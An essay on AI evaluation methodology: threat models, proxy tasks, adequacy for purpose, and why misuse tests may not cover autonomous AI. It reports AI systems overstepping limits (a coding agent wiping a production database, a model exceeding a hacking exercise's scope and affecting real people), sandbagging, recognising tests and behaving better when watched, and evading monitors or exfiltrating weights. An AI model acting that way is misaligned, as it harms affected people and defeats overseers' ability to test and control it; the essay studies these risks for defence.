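# Threat models and capability measures in AI evaluation: when one built for one purpose is fit for another

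## How evaluations simplify threats and capabilities

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. AI companies run evaluations on their own models, and government institutes and independent organisations run them too. Many measure ordinary usefulness, such as how well a model writes code. Others concern severe harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a hospital's computers, or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) acting in ways its operators cannot stop.

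Evaluators cannot directly test whether an AI system could help cause harms such as an epidemic, so they simplify. They reduce the danger to a threat model, an account of who or what could cause a harm, by what route, with what resources and against what defences. They reduce the system to a capability abstraction, a simplified representation of what it can do, such as a suite of tasks, a level on a scale or a single score. An evaluation's purpose is the decision or question that its result informs.

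Threat models and test suites cost a lot to build, so people reuse them. A company may build a test to decide whether to release a chatbot to the public, and later cite the same test to argue that agents running on the same model can safely work inside the company. Even if the test served the first purpose well, it may not serve the second.

### From a feared harm to a decision

Suppose a company worries that criminals will use its model to lock up hospitals' records and demand ransoms. The table shows the choices that lead from that worry to a decision about release. Evaluators make similar choices in every test they design.

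| Link | In the hospital example | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Hospitals lose their records and pay a ransom | Other harms from the same skills, such as spying |
| Actor | A small criminal group with little training | States, insiders, an AI agent acting on its own |
| Route | A deceptive email, spread through the network, encryption of files | Other ways in, and most of what defenders do in response |
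| Needed capabilities | Writing malicious code, finding weak points | Money, patience, and the ways modest skills combine |
| Proxy tasks | Exercises on a practice network | Live defenders and real consequences |
| Score | Share of exercises solved | Which exercises the model failed, and how narrowly |
| Threshold | A score at which the company adds safeguards | How steeply the danger rises on either side of the line |
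| Decision | Release with or without the safeguards | Who bears the cost if the score misled everyone |

Every test has to leave out part of the attack, because a test that included everything would be the attack itself. But tests leave out different kinds of things, and a high score at the bottom of the table can lead readers to miss a large gap near the top.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, tried to put numbers on the whole chain. Their complaint, from the risk-management organisation SaferAI, is that AI companies set thresholds for capabilities and never for the risks themselves. They describe each scenario by its actor, its target and its vector (the means of attack), and then estimate four quantities:

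expected yearly damage = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Experts first estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then estimate how each quantity would change if a model reached a given score on some benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. The difference is the model's uplift, the improvement over what people could do without it. A simulation combines the experts' ranges into a claim of the form "an X% chance of more than $Y in damage a year".

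In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each attempt five attacks a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million of damage, for a total of $10 million a year. If AI doubles the success rate, the total rises to $20 million. If AI leaves the success rate unchanged but makes attacks so easy that the number of groups rises to 1,000, the total rises to $100 million. A benchmark of hacking skill bears most directly on the success rate. It doesn't measure how many people attempt attacks. Murray and colleagues have to estimate that number from expert judgement because few data yet link actual losses to AI systems, so their totals are uncertain. Separating the four quantities is still useful because the evaluator must then state which of them a score is evidence about.

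Proxy tasks, which are lower down the chain, are safe, testable tasks whose results evaluators take as evidence about dangerous ones. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that performance on such tasks does not always predict what happens in real settings, especially when people and AI work together. It proposes measuring how similar tasks are along several dimensions, and trusting a proxy only after it has predicted performance on neighbouring tasks with an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, meaning that it accounts for more than a quarter of the variation on tasks it was not fitted to. This is a modest bar, and evaluators still cannot measure how well the nearest safe task predicts the dangerous one, because nobody may run the dangerous one.

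Whether a capability becomes a threat depends on the setting as much as on the skill. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the meaning of a dangerous-capability test depends on whether the tested abilities carry over to the environments, tools and permissions of the feared pathway. Several moderate abilities can combine into effective action in the right workflow, and a narrow ability can matter a great deal if the system that has it controls something important.

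A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer commits to act. OpenAI's framework uses threat models to help set its thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that the company keeps a threat model for each category of danger it tracks. A capability counts as "High" if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and as "Critical" if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models. Outside experts contribute information, but no third party validates the result.

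Even good evidence at every link does not make a good chain. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, puts the point in a formula:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Here C₁ and C₂ are two inferences, and "Warr" means that the evidence for an inference is strong enough for its intended use. The formula means that sound evidence for each inference is not enough to support the two in sequence. In the hospital example, one study might show that a bare model solves practice exercises, and another that criminals using a finished product with safeguards rarely get into real networks. Both findings can be right, but the first does not supply the starting point of the second, because the studies concern different systems used by different people. Reynolds asks evaluators to check that inferences match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period wherever they join.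 The paper also gives a real case in which vendors advertised legal-research tools as free of hallucinations, meaning invented facts or citations, based on how they had built them. Magesh and colleagues later measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intent and they cannot readily correct or stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classifies the two separately. According to IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, it places cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions, along with unreliability.

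Research agendas also treat risk areas separately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors, calls for different tests in each area. For cyber misuse, it recommends better threat models and harder tests of attacking skill, and for biology, studies of uplift. For loss of control, it recommends evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may hide what it can do.

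Misuse and loss-of-control tests assume different threat actors. In a misuse test, a human supplies the intent. *PropensityBench* (2025) instead treats the AI agent itself as the threat actor. It gives the agent simulated dangerous tools, puts it under pressure such as a deadline or scarce resources, and records whether it takes a forbidden shortcut. It therefore measures propensity (what a system tends to do), whereas most misuse tests measure capability (what it could do if asked). The two threats can overlap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that people could also cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems.

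Writers also disagree about how severe a situation must be to count as "loss of control". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that covers a coding assistant that ignores an instruction. The 2026 Safety Report requires that regaining control be "extremely costly or impossible". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) objects that most of this literature never explains what control is.

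Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, answered the disagreement with three degrees.

- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and that people can contain fairly easily. One coding system wiped a production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
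- Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one published scenario an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until people pull the machines offline.
- Strict loss of control covers events of maximal severity and permanence, such as human extinction.

Only the bounded and strict degrees count as loss of control proper in this scheme. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) similarly bases its own scheme on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" recovery.

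The Apollo scheme is based on a literature review. Stix and colleagues went through 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, and kept the 12 that gave enough detail to estimate economic cost. They classed eight as bounded and four as strict. They placed the scenarios on two axes, severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They set the floor for bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage, which is the $1 billion threshold for a national-level cyberattack on data from a 2011 US government risk assessment, adjusted for inflation.

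The evidence for these boundaries is weaker than the chart makes it look. Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both axes, so every point falls on one diagonal, and the chart does not distinguish a severe but brief event from a mild but persistent one. The least costly of the 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion, so the literature provides no evidence on whether the floor should be $1.4 billion or ten times higher. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that none of the boundaries is exact.

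The names are still worth keeping, but whether to count the wiped database depends on the purpose of the count. A government planning its emergency response has good reason to leave deviations out, since it does not want an alarm every time a coding assistant misbehaves. An evaluator looking for early signs of trouble wants to record them, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that some deviations may warn of more serious problems.

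### What evaluations are for

Most evaluations of severe risk serve one of four purposes. One is to help decide whether to release a model to outsiders, and with which safeguards. Such a test must be accurate near the threshold, but errors far from it do little damage. Murray and colleagues hold that a go/no-go decision also needs scenarios that represent a large part of the risk space, so one well-made scenario is not enough.

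Decisions about internal use cover a company's own staff and agents, sometimes months before any customer sees the model. The safeguards used for public release may be absent, and the agents may hold credentials for the company's code. A score from an isolated practice network is only partial evidence about the risks in this setting.

A forecaster who wants to know when models will reach some ability most needs a measure that means the same thing over years and across models. The measure need not be closely tied to any actual harm, as long as its trend is steady and the forecaster knows roughly what it tracks.

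Public assurance is evidence for people who have no particular reason to trust the company, so they need to be able to check it or know that someone independent has. A threat model that only an internal group has approved may be good enough for the company's own decision but give these people little assurance.

These demands can conflict. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) discusses a related case, the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. A good definition for forecasting ties AGI to a measurable trend, while a good definition for adjudication, where independent evaluators must decide whether a given system is AGI, is hard for companies with a stake in the verdict to manipulate. A trend that a company can inflate by training on the test may still be useful to a forecaster who corrects for it, but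 it would make a poor public standard.

### Adequacy for purpose

Philosophers of science have a worked-out account of fitness for purpose. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, starts from the observation that scientists usually know their models are false. A climate simulation, for example, leaves some things out and idealises others. Testing whether such a model is true makes little sense, and a good match with past data can lead people to trust its other results when they shouldn't. Parker proposes testing whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, and distinguishes two senses of adequacy.

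A model is adequate in an instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. A model is adequate in a context if, across uses of a certain type, its users are very likely to achieve the purpose. The required likelihood depends on the stakes.

A schematic transit map, with its straight lines and evenly spaced stations, shows the difference between being adequate for a type of use and being adequate in one instance. Nearly all travellers who use the map to find where two lines meet succeed, so it is adequate for that type of use. Suppose one traveller uses it to decide whether to walk to the next station. The two dots are a thumb's width apart, so she guesses the walk will take ten minutes, and it does. The map was adequate in that instance, but it is still a bad tool for estimating walking distances. Its designer spaced the stations for legibility, and at the edge of the city the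 same thumb's width can cover three miles.

Nothing about the map changed between the two uses. Adequacy, on Parker's account, is a relation between a model and several things at once, given the purpose:

- The target is the part of the world the model represents. For changing trains it is the pattern of connections, which the map gets right. For walking it is the streets, which the map barely shows.
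- The user has certain abilities and knowledge. A map that relies on colour alone fails a colour-blind traveller, however correct it is.
- The method is how the user works with the model. Tracing a line with a finger works, and laying a ruler across the map does not, unless the user also has a table of true distances to correct the reading.
- The circumstances are the conditions of use. Weekend engineering works can defeat a map that served well on Friday, and a traveller with thirty seconds on a platform cannot study a complicated one.

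In one of Parker's examples, equations are very accurate but too complex for their users to find an explanation in them. In another, an idealisation in a computer model amplifies the usual errors in its input data. The model then predicts poorly, though it would predict well if scientists estimated its starting conditions differently.

A model's adequacy for a purpose is different from how accurately it represents its target. Accuracy depends only on the model and its target, so it stays the same when the user changes, and an evaluator can check it one feature at a time. Adequacy is harder to check this way because two large errors may cancel, and correcting only one of them would then make the predictions worse. A less accurate model can also be more adequate. A geographically faithful transit map, for example, places the central stations so close together that travellers struggle to read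 it. Parker describes a study of water policy in the Rhine delta by Haasnoot and colleagues, who needed a model that was fast as well as accurate enough because they wanted to compare many possible policies within a five-year programme. A more detailed but slower simulation would have served them less well.

Errors that cancel out are a particular hazard when an evaluation built for one purpose is used for another. Suppose a hacking test overstates an AI system's ability by leaving out live defenders, but also understates it through weak elicitation. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, training or computing budget. The two errors might roughly cancel out for a criminal group with little money, but they would not for a state agency that spends a thousand times as much on computing, and nothing in the test results would show this.

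Parker uses "fitness" to mean adequacy that comes in degrees. Some purposes can be achieved more or less well, so one can rank the possible levels of achievement from barely acceptable to the best hoped for. One model is fitter than another if it is adequate for a higher level.

An evaluator can check whether a model is adequate by examining how it was built, testing its components, trying it in a sample of its intended uses, or trying it in other uses and inferring how it would perform in the intended ones. Examining how a model was built is sometimes enough to reject it. For example, a climate model with no internal ocean dynamics cannot be used to learn how ocean dynamics will change. Trying the model in its intended use gives the strongest support, but for some purposes that is unacceptable. Scientists would not want to wait for a breach at a nuclear reactor to test a simulation of how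 radioactive material drifts. They may test it on other materials in other places instead, but if those places are flat and the reactor is among hills, a good result gives only weak support. Evaluators of severe AI harm nearly always face the same problem, because testing a model in its intended use would mean waiting for the harm to occur.

### Objections and replies

Parker considers four worries about the view, one of which is that it requires too much of evaluators. If they must weigh target, user, method, circumstances and goal together, the verdict may often be "unclear". Katzav concluded that scientists should stop assessing climate models for adequacy and ask only whether their results are real possibilities, meaning outcomes that nobody has good reason to rule out. Parker replies that revealing real possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one than prediction. An evaluator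 who cannot show that a model is adequate for a hard purpose can look for a related, easier purpose that still matters. If there is none, the uncertainty comes from the evidence rather than from a flaw in the view. In the handbook chapter *Model Evaluation*, Parker (2024) grants that scarce observations and opaque models sometimes rule out a confident verdict.

Of the four worries, this one has the most force for AI evaluation, and the reply to it limits what a test can be used for. A test may be adequate for showing that a model can do something dangerous, but not for showing that a model that fails the test can't. It is honest to claim only the first use, but a company that wants to release a model without safeguards needs the second.

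The other objections are easier to answer. Parker sees no reason why accurate representation cannot itself be a purpose, so the view also covers scientists who just want an accurate picture of the world and have no further use in mind. The verdict applies to a model in a given use, which answers the objection that the view blames an excellent model for its unskilled users. Scientists do want to know whether a tool will work with the methods and people they have. If it won't, the remedy may well be to train the user or improve the method rather than change the model.

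Lastly, the view might seem to value convenience as much as truth. Parker accepts that very accurate models serve many purposes and are often preferable, but adds that speed and ease of use can determine whether scientists reach their goals today. Faster computers will remove some of these practical limits, but probably not the limits of human understanding.

### When one group makes the data and another uses them

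A benchmark score is closer to data than to a climate simulation, because it comes from running the AI system on a set of tasks, grading the answers and averaging the grades. *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose* (Bokulich and Parker, 2021) extends the adequacy-for-purpose standard to "data models", its term for processed products of data, such as a corrected series of measurements or a graph.

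Bokulich and Parker's main example is a rain gauge that reads 35 millimetres. Wind carries some rain past the gauge, so the reading is too low. A meteorologist who knows this can still use it to tell whether more than 10 millimetres fell. The raw reading can't tell her whether more than 40 millimetres fell, but with wind records and an equation for the loss she might correct it to 41. Bokulich and Parker call data *adequate given resources* when the user has the means to make them fit the purpose, even if the raw data do not.

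Weak elicitation makes a capability score underestimate what a model can do. A model that passes a danger threshold despite weak prompting still counts as having passed. A score just below the threshold is little evidence that the model lacks the capability, unless the evaluator knows how much the weak prompting lowered its score. The same score can therefore be good evidence for adding safeguards but poor evidence for removing them.

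Bokulich and Parker distinguish reuse, which is using data to answer the same question again, from repurposing, which is using them to answer a new one. Repurposing can work well. The Mars rover Curiosity carried accelerometers and gyroscopes to keep it upright on rough ground. Kevin Lewis and colleagues recalibrated the readings, corrected for the influences that now counted as errors, and used them to measure small changes in gravity as the rover climbed Mount Sharp. From these they inferred that the rock below was too light ever to have lain under five kilometres of sediment. They could convert the navigation data to this new purpose because they knew what the instruments had measured and how. Bokulich and Parker conclude that a dataset should come with a record of its history, including its original purpose, because later users can tell from that purpose which errors the collectors guarded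 against and which they let pass.

In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) argues that adequacy for purpose can fail to be a good tool of evaluation when the people who generate data and the people who use them are separate groups. The case comes from microbiome bioinformatics, the computational study of communities of microbes, and leads Wallis to distinguish three senses of "data model".

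The same difficulty arises in AI evaluation. Developers who build a benchmark for unknown future users have no definite purpose to test it against. Later users have a purpose, but may not know which prompts the testers tried, how much computing power they allowed or which tasks they excluded. As a result, neither group is well placed to judge whether the benchmark is fit for a particular use. Reynolds describes the same split between AI developers and deployers, in which no single party sees every step from the test to its consequences.

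Bokulich and Parker's advice to pass the history along is a partial answer. It helps with prompts and budgets, but less with information that the producer has already averaged away. Reynolds shows how an average can erase differences between tasks that a later user needs. Two models that each solve half of a test suite get the same average score, even if one solves only the easy half and the other solves a half that includes the one task the later user fears. Reynolds therefore wants source reports to keep the detail that later claims will require, but this is hard when the producer cannot foresee those claims. Wallis's challenge doesn't refute the idea that quality depends on purpose, but it does cast doubt on the assumption that somebody is in a position to check.

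An evaluation may be only partly fit for a new purpose. Someone walking through a city can use a transit map to find the order of stations along a line, but not to judge the distance between them. The separable parts of a threat model and its tests include the actor, the route, the tasks, the tools and budget, the scoring, and the threshold. Reusing an evaluation requires working out which of these simplifications still suit the new purpose and which need to be rebuilt.

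## Why a misuse test may not cover an AI acting on its own

A test of whether a criminal could misuse a model may not show what the model could do on its own initiative, even though the actor looks like the easiest part of an evaluation to change. Suppose a company has tried hard to get its model to break into a practice network, as a criminal might, and the model failed. The model might still be able to break in on its own initiative. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, November 2024), a short paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the clearest explanation of why. It predates every current model, but little in its argument depends on a particular one.

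Under their safety plans at the time, developers identified threat routes, tested models on proxy tasks, and used the results to make a decision, as in the hospital example. If a model failed the tasks, the developer concluded that it probably lacked the dangerous ability. That conclusion depends on three assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart ask whether each can be justified, both for people misusing the system and for a system that acts autonomously and is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something its developers did not intend.

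An evaluator who worries about misuse is competing with other humans and can hope to be better than they are at drawing out what a model can do. When an AI acts on its own, the evaluator has no human skill level to measure against.

### Three assumptions about existing models

One assumption is that evaluators have considered every relevant threat route. For misuse, they must find every route an attacker could find. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may manage this with help from domain experts, though it gets harder when the attacker has a state's resources. Finding every route open to an autonomous system is harder still, because the system may notice routes that humans do not. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), published a month later, gives the example of a language model also trained on genomic data, which might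 spot biological threats that people miss.

That example also shows that the contrast is weaker than it looks, because a human attacker who questions the model might learn whatever it finds. The December paper accepts that unknown routes are a problem for both kinds of risk. The remaining difference is one of degree, since the attacker has to ask a useful question and recognise a useful answer, while an autonomous system doesn't have to do either.

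The next assumption is that the proxy tasks are valid. If failing a proxy is to count as evidence of safety, then success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the dangerous task. In symbols, where D means that the model can do the dangerous task and P that it can do the proxy:

D ⇒ P, and therefore not-P ⇒ not-D

An AI that lacks the tested skill can be assumed unable to cause a given harm only if every route to that harm requires the skill. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could justify this assumption for misuse if they understand the routes as well as the attackers do. They see no way to justify it for autonomous systems, because a system might use a route in some non-human way that doesn't require the skill.

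An AI acting on its own may have an ordinary way around the task that a misuse test uses as a proxy. Suppose the test asks a model to find a flaw in a network's outer defences. A criminal outside the network has to get past those defences somehow, but a coding agent that already works inside the company may hold a password. The agent's failure to find the flaw is therefore no evidence about what it could do with the access it has.

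The third assumption is that the evaluators have elicited everything the model can do. The December paper gives an example of how far they can fall short. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one common class of memory errors. Project Naptime gave the same model a new scaffold, the software through which a model uses tools and works in steps. With the new scaffold, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly.

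With misuse, evaluators only have to find what attackers could find, and they can give themselves advantages. They can test a version of the model without safety training, or fine-tune it (train it further) on the dangerous task, while the public gets only monitored access. They lose these advantages if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so a company that relies on them is assuming that its computer security will hold. Barnett and Thiergart expect evaluators to outdo amateurs but are much less sure about states, partly because outsiders cannot see what a state can do. They also thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 missed important routes or elicited too little of what the models could do, so "justifiable for misuse" means justifiable in principle and only after much more work.

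For an autonomous system, evaluators have to come close to what the paper calls the "true limit" of the model's capabilities, and nobody has a method for telling when they have reached it. They may not know the right technique for drawing out a capability, or the model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning can counter sandbagging where people have good examples to train on, such as known security flaws, but it can't for a kind of flaw that no human has discovered, because there are no examples.

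### Which results carry over

Barnett and Thiergart's argument is about tests that a model fails. Successes carry over much better to an AI acting on its own, because the model has the ability it showed whether a criminal or the model itself chooses the goal. The main thing to check is how much of the work a human did during the test.

Some failures in misuse tests also carry over to a model acting alone, when they occur at a step that every route requires. Suppose a model can copy itself out of a company's systems only by operating a computer through typed commands. Testers studying criminal misuse fine-tune the model and have an expert correct its errors, but it still cannot complete a short sequence of commands. Their result also applies to the model acting alone, since it would normally have less help. This inference holds only if the step is unavoidable and the model tried to complete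 it.

This is a good argument for weak models, and Google DeepMind's researchers rely on it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls it an inability safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. The researchers considered the inability case appropriate for the models of 2025 against both misuse and misalignment, but warned that for misalignment it "may stop applying soon".

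That argument has since become much harder to make. In June 2026, the independent evaluator METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but could not establish one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgement on past trends and information from Anthropic as well as on the tests.

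Reusing an autonomy test to measure misuse creates a different problem, because the test can badly understate what an AI could do with a human's help. Suppose a task has ten steps, and an agent can do nine of them perfectly but can't do the other, which requires a phone call to confirm someone's identity. If the test counts only completed tasks, the agent scores zero. But a criminal would make the phone call himself and leave the other nine steps to the agent.

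Shah and colleagues describe two methods that help here. Evaluators can set milestones within a task and record how far the agent gets, instead of only whether it passes. They can also run trials that measure human uplift.

People may also supply abilities that a misaligned system lacks. Shah and colleagues describe an AI that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights. So even when the threat is loss of control, a score of zero on a task the AI attempts without help is less reassuring than it looks.

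A misuse test can also produce evidence about autonomous behaviour, even if it wasn't designed to. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Those nine runs are evidence about what the model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. If all 43 runs had stayed within scope, that would have been only weak reassurance, because the exercise tested the model's skill and did little to test its restraint.

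### How Google DeepMind separates misuse and misalignment

Shah and colleagues divide risks by which actor has bad intent, because the defences differ. In misuse the adversary is the user, while in misalignment it is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Misalignment in this sense is broader than loss of control because it includes a system that gives convincing answers that it "knows" to be wrong.

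The misuse assessment starts with the attackers, including their motives and what the model would add to their existing tools. The company uses this to set capability thresholds, then runs proxy tasks that indicate whether a model is near one. If the model is below the threshold, the inability case is enough. If it is above, the company adds safeguards, and a red team (people who play the attacker) tries to defeat them. Real attackers may put in much more effort than the red team, so the company gives the red team advantages to compensate, such as full knowledge of the defences.

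For misalignment, the plan is to train the model under good oversight and then add defences that assume the training failed, treating the model like an untrusted insider. Shah and colleagues list three other kinds of safety case for when a developer can no longer argue that the model is unable to cause harm. The developer can argue that they would notice and correct harmful actions, that training gave the model the intended goal, or that they understand the finished model well enough to certify it. Shah and colleagues describe the last as far off.

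The argument that harmful behaviour would be noticed and corrected, usually called control, uses a test adapted from misuse evaluation. The red team prompts or fine-tunes the model to attempt a safe stand-in for harm, and the evaluators see whether the defences stop it. Because humans supply the intent, the evaluators don't need to know what goals the model would pursue if left alone. This avoids one of the hardest problems in Barnett and Thiergart's account, but the red team must still bring out the model's full skill at evading its monitors. If those monitors are themselves AI systems, they might also be misaligned and deliberately fail to report what they detect. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from AISI's pre-release testing that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent are weakening, some faster than they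 had expected.

DeepMind's standard for elicitation shows where Barnett and Thiergart's objection applies. Shah and colleagues want evaluators to put in effort comparable to that of "a motivated bad actor". They suspect that going further would be a poor use of effort, but leave open how much is right. This standard is sensible for misuse. But when the same scores are used to argue that a misaligned model is unable to cause harm on its own, they support a weaker conclusion, because there is no bad actor whose effort the evaluators could match.

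### Models that recognise tests

Barnett and Thiergart presented deliberate underperformance as a possibility. A year later, AISI's December 2025 report found that models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but found no evidence that they attempted it spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

To underperform only in tests, a model has to recognise them, and the evidence on whether models do so has grown quickly. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. Another model played the users and simulated the tool results. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. They also searched the transcripts for remarks about testing. An early version of Claude Opus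 4.5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Souly and colleagues distinguish two things that can make a model suspect it is being tested. The first is the environment, such as a tool that returns obviously fake results. They made the environment more realistic by rebuilding the tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the models could then hardly tell the simulation from real use on ordinary coding tasks. Most did worse than chance at picking out the test, and the best was right 62% of the time. The second is the task itself. A request that offers a chance to sabotage safety research looks like a test however realistic the environment is, and on those tasks the models still found the simulation more test-like than real use.

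UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports a much higher figure, with a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considering in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Other developers' models show similar signs. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) says that Chinese models went from recognizing almost no tests to nearly matching American models within months.

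It would be a mistake to infer a trend from 12.7% to 96%, because the tests and the ways of counting differ. A model can also consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently because of it. If a model suspected a test 96% of the time in ordinary use too, it might behave the same in both settings, and its test results would then still be representative. Souly and colleagues make this point about suspicion that comes from the task.

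So it matters most how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, and few people have measured this. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic published little on this for Mythos 5.2. The company did report that in 43% of its audit transcripts the model's internal states connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But this figure doesn't show whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much.

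A small experiment suggests that a model may cheat much less when it knows it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat, then added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the line made almost no difference (57% without it, 53% with it). The experiment took a couple of days and used only one environment, and the author calls the result tentative. If it holds up, an evaluator whose test was that easy to recognise would have seen about a fifth of the cheating that occurred without the line.

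A model that suspects it is in a simulation does not always behave better. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated reruns of versions of AISI's hacking exercise. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seemed to think that nothing was real. Good behaviour should count for less when the model had the same suspicion.

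Deliberate underperformance weakens tests of an autonomous system more than tests of misuse. Barnett and Thiergart raise it only in connection with autonomy, which is a little too narrow, because a model that held back for evaluators and then helped a criminal would spoil a misuse test as well. But if the model holds back for everyone, the criminal gets no more out of it than the evaluators did. A misaligned system acting alone can hold back in the test and use its full ability later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that testing before release is still necessary but cannot be the main safeguard against loss of control, and that developers should rely more on staged release and live monitoring.

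### What a pass is worth

A simple calculation shows how much a weaker test costs. All the numbers are illustrative. Suppose there is a 10% chance, before any testing, that a model is dangerous, and that 90% of safe models pass the test. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model is dangerous after it passes is

P(dangerous | pass) = (p × m) / (p × m + (1 − p) × s)

where p is the prior chance of danger (0.1), m is the share of dangerous models that the test misses, and s is the share of safe models that pass (0.9). Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe, and 810 of the safe ones pass.

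| Share of dangerous models the test catches | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance that a passing model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 810 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 50 | 810 | 5.8% |
| 10% | 90 | 810 | 10% |
| 0% | 100 | 810 | 11% |

One test can belong in two rows at once. A hacking test might catch 90% of the models that would be dangerous in a criminal's hands and only 50% of those that would be dangerous on their own. The same pass then leaves almost five times as much risk for the second threat, and nothing on the score sheet differs. (The prior would probably differ between the threats too.)

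When the test catches only 10% of dangerous models, they pass exactly as often as safe ones, so a pass doesn't help tell the two apart. In the bottom row, every dangerous model recognises the test and passes on purpose. Only safe models fail, so a pass makes it slightly more likely that a model is dangerous.

Evaluators don't know which row applies to a severe harm, because finding out would require a collection of models already known to be dangerous. The stress tests that Shah and colleagues describe are a partial substitute. Researchers can deliberately build models with a known fault, and an evaluator could count how many of them a test finds, though faults that arise by accident in training may be harder to spot.

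### Warnings about models that do not exist yet

Developers also use evaluations to decide whether it is safe to train the next model. They cannot test a model that does not exist yet, so they test the current one for precursor capabilities, which should appear before the dangerous ones and give warning. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this approach. Three repeat the earlier assumptions about threat routes, proxy tasks and elicitation, but for a harder target. The other four are that the dangerous capabilities require the precursors, that the gap between the two is wide enough, that evaluators track everything that drives capabilities, and that their forecasts are accurate.

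They think tracking is the most likely to work, provided that developers honestly report their data, algorithms and computing power. They accept that some abilities plausibly emerge in order, since a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But nobody can rigorously show that dangerous abilities in general emerge in order, and forecasters have no track record.

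The gap between the precursor and the danger may be narrower than expected, so that a model passes one scheduled evaluation and is dangerous by the next. The two may also arrive together because a third factor produces both, in which case more frequent testing does not help. A developer surprised by a misuse risk can still test the finished model and decide not to release it. With a misaligned model that may be too late, because training it and using it internally could themselves lead to a loss of control.

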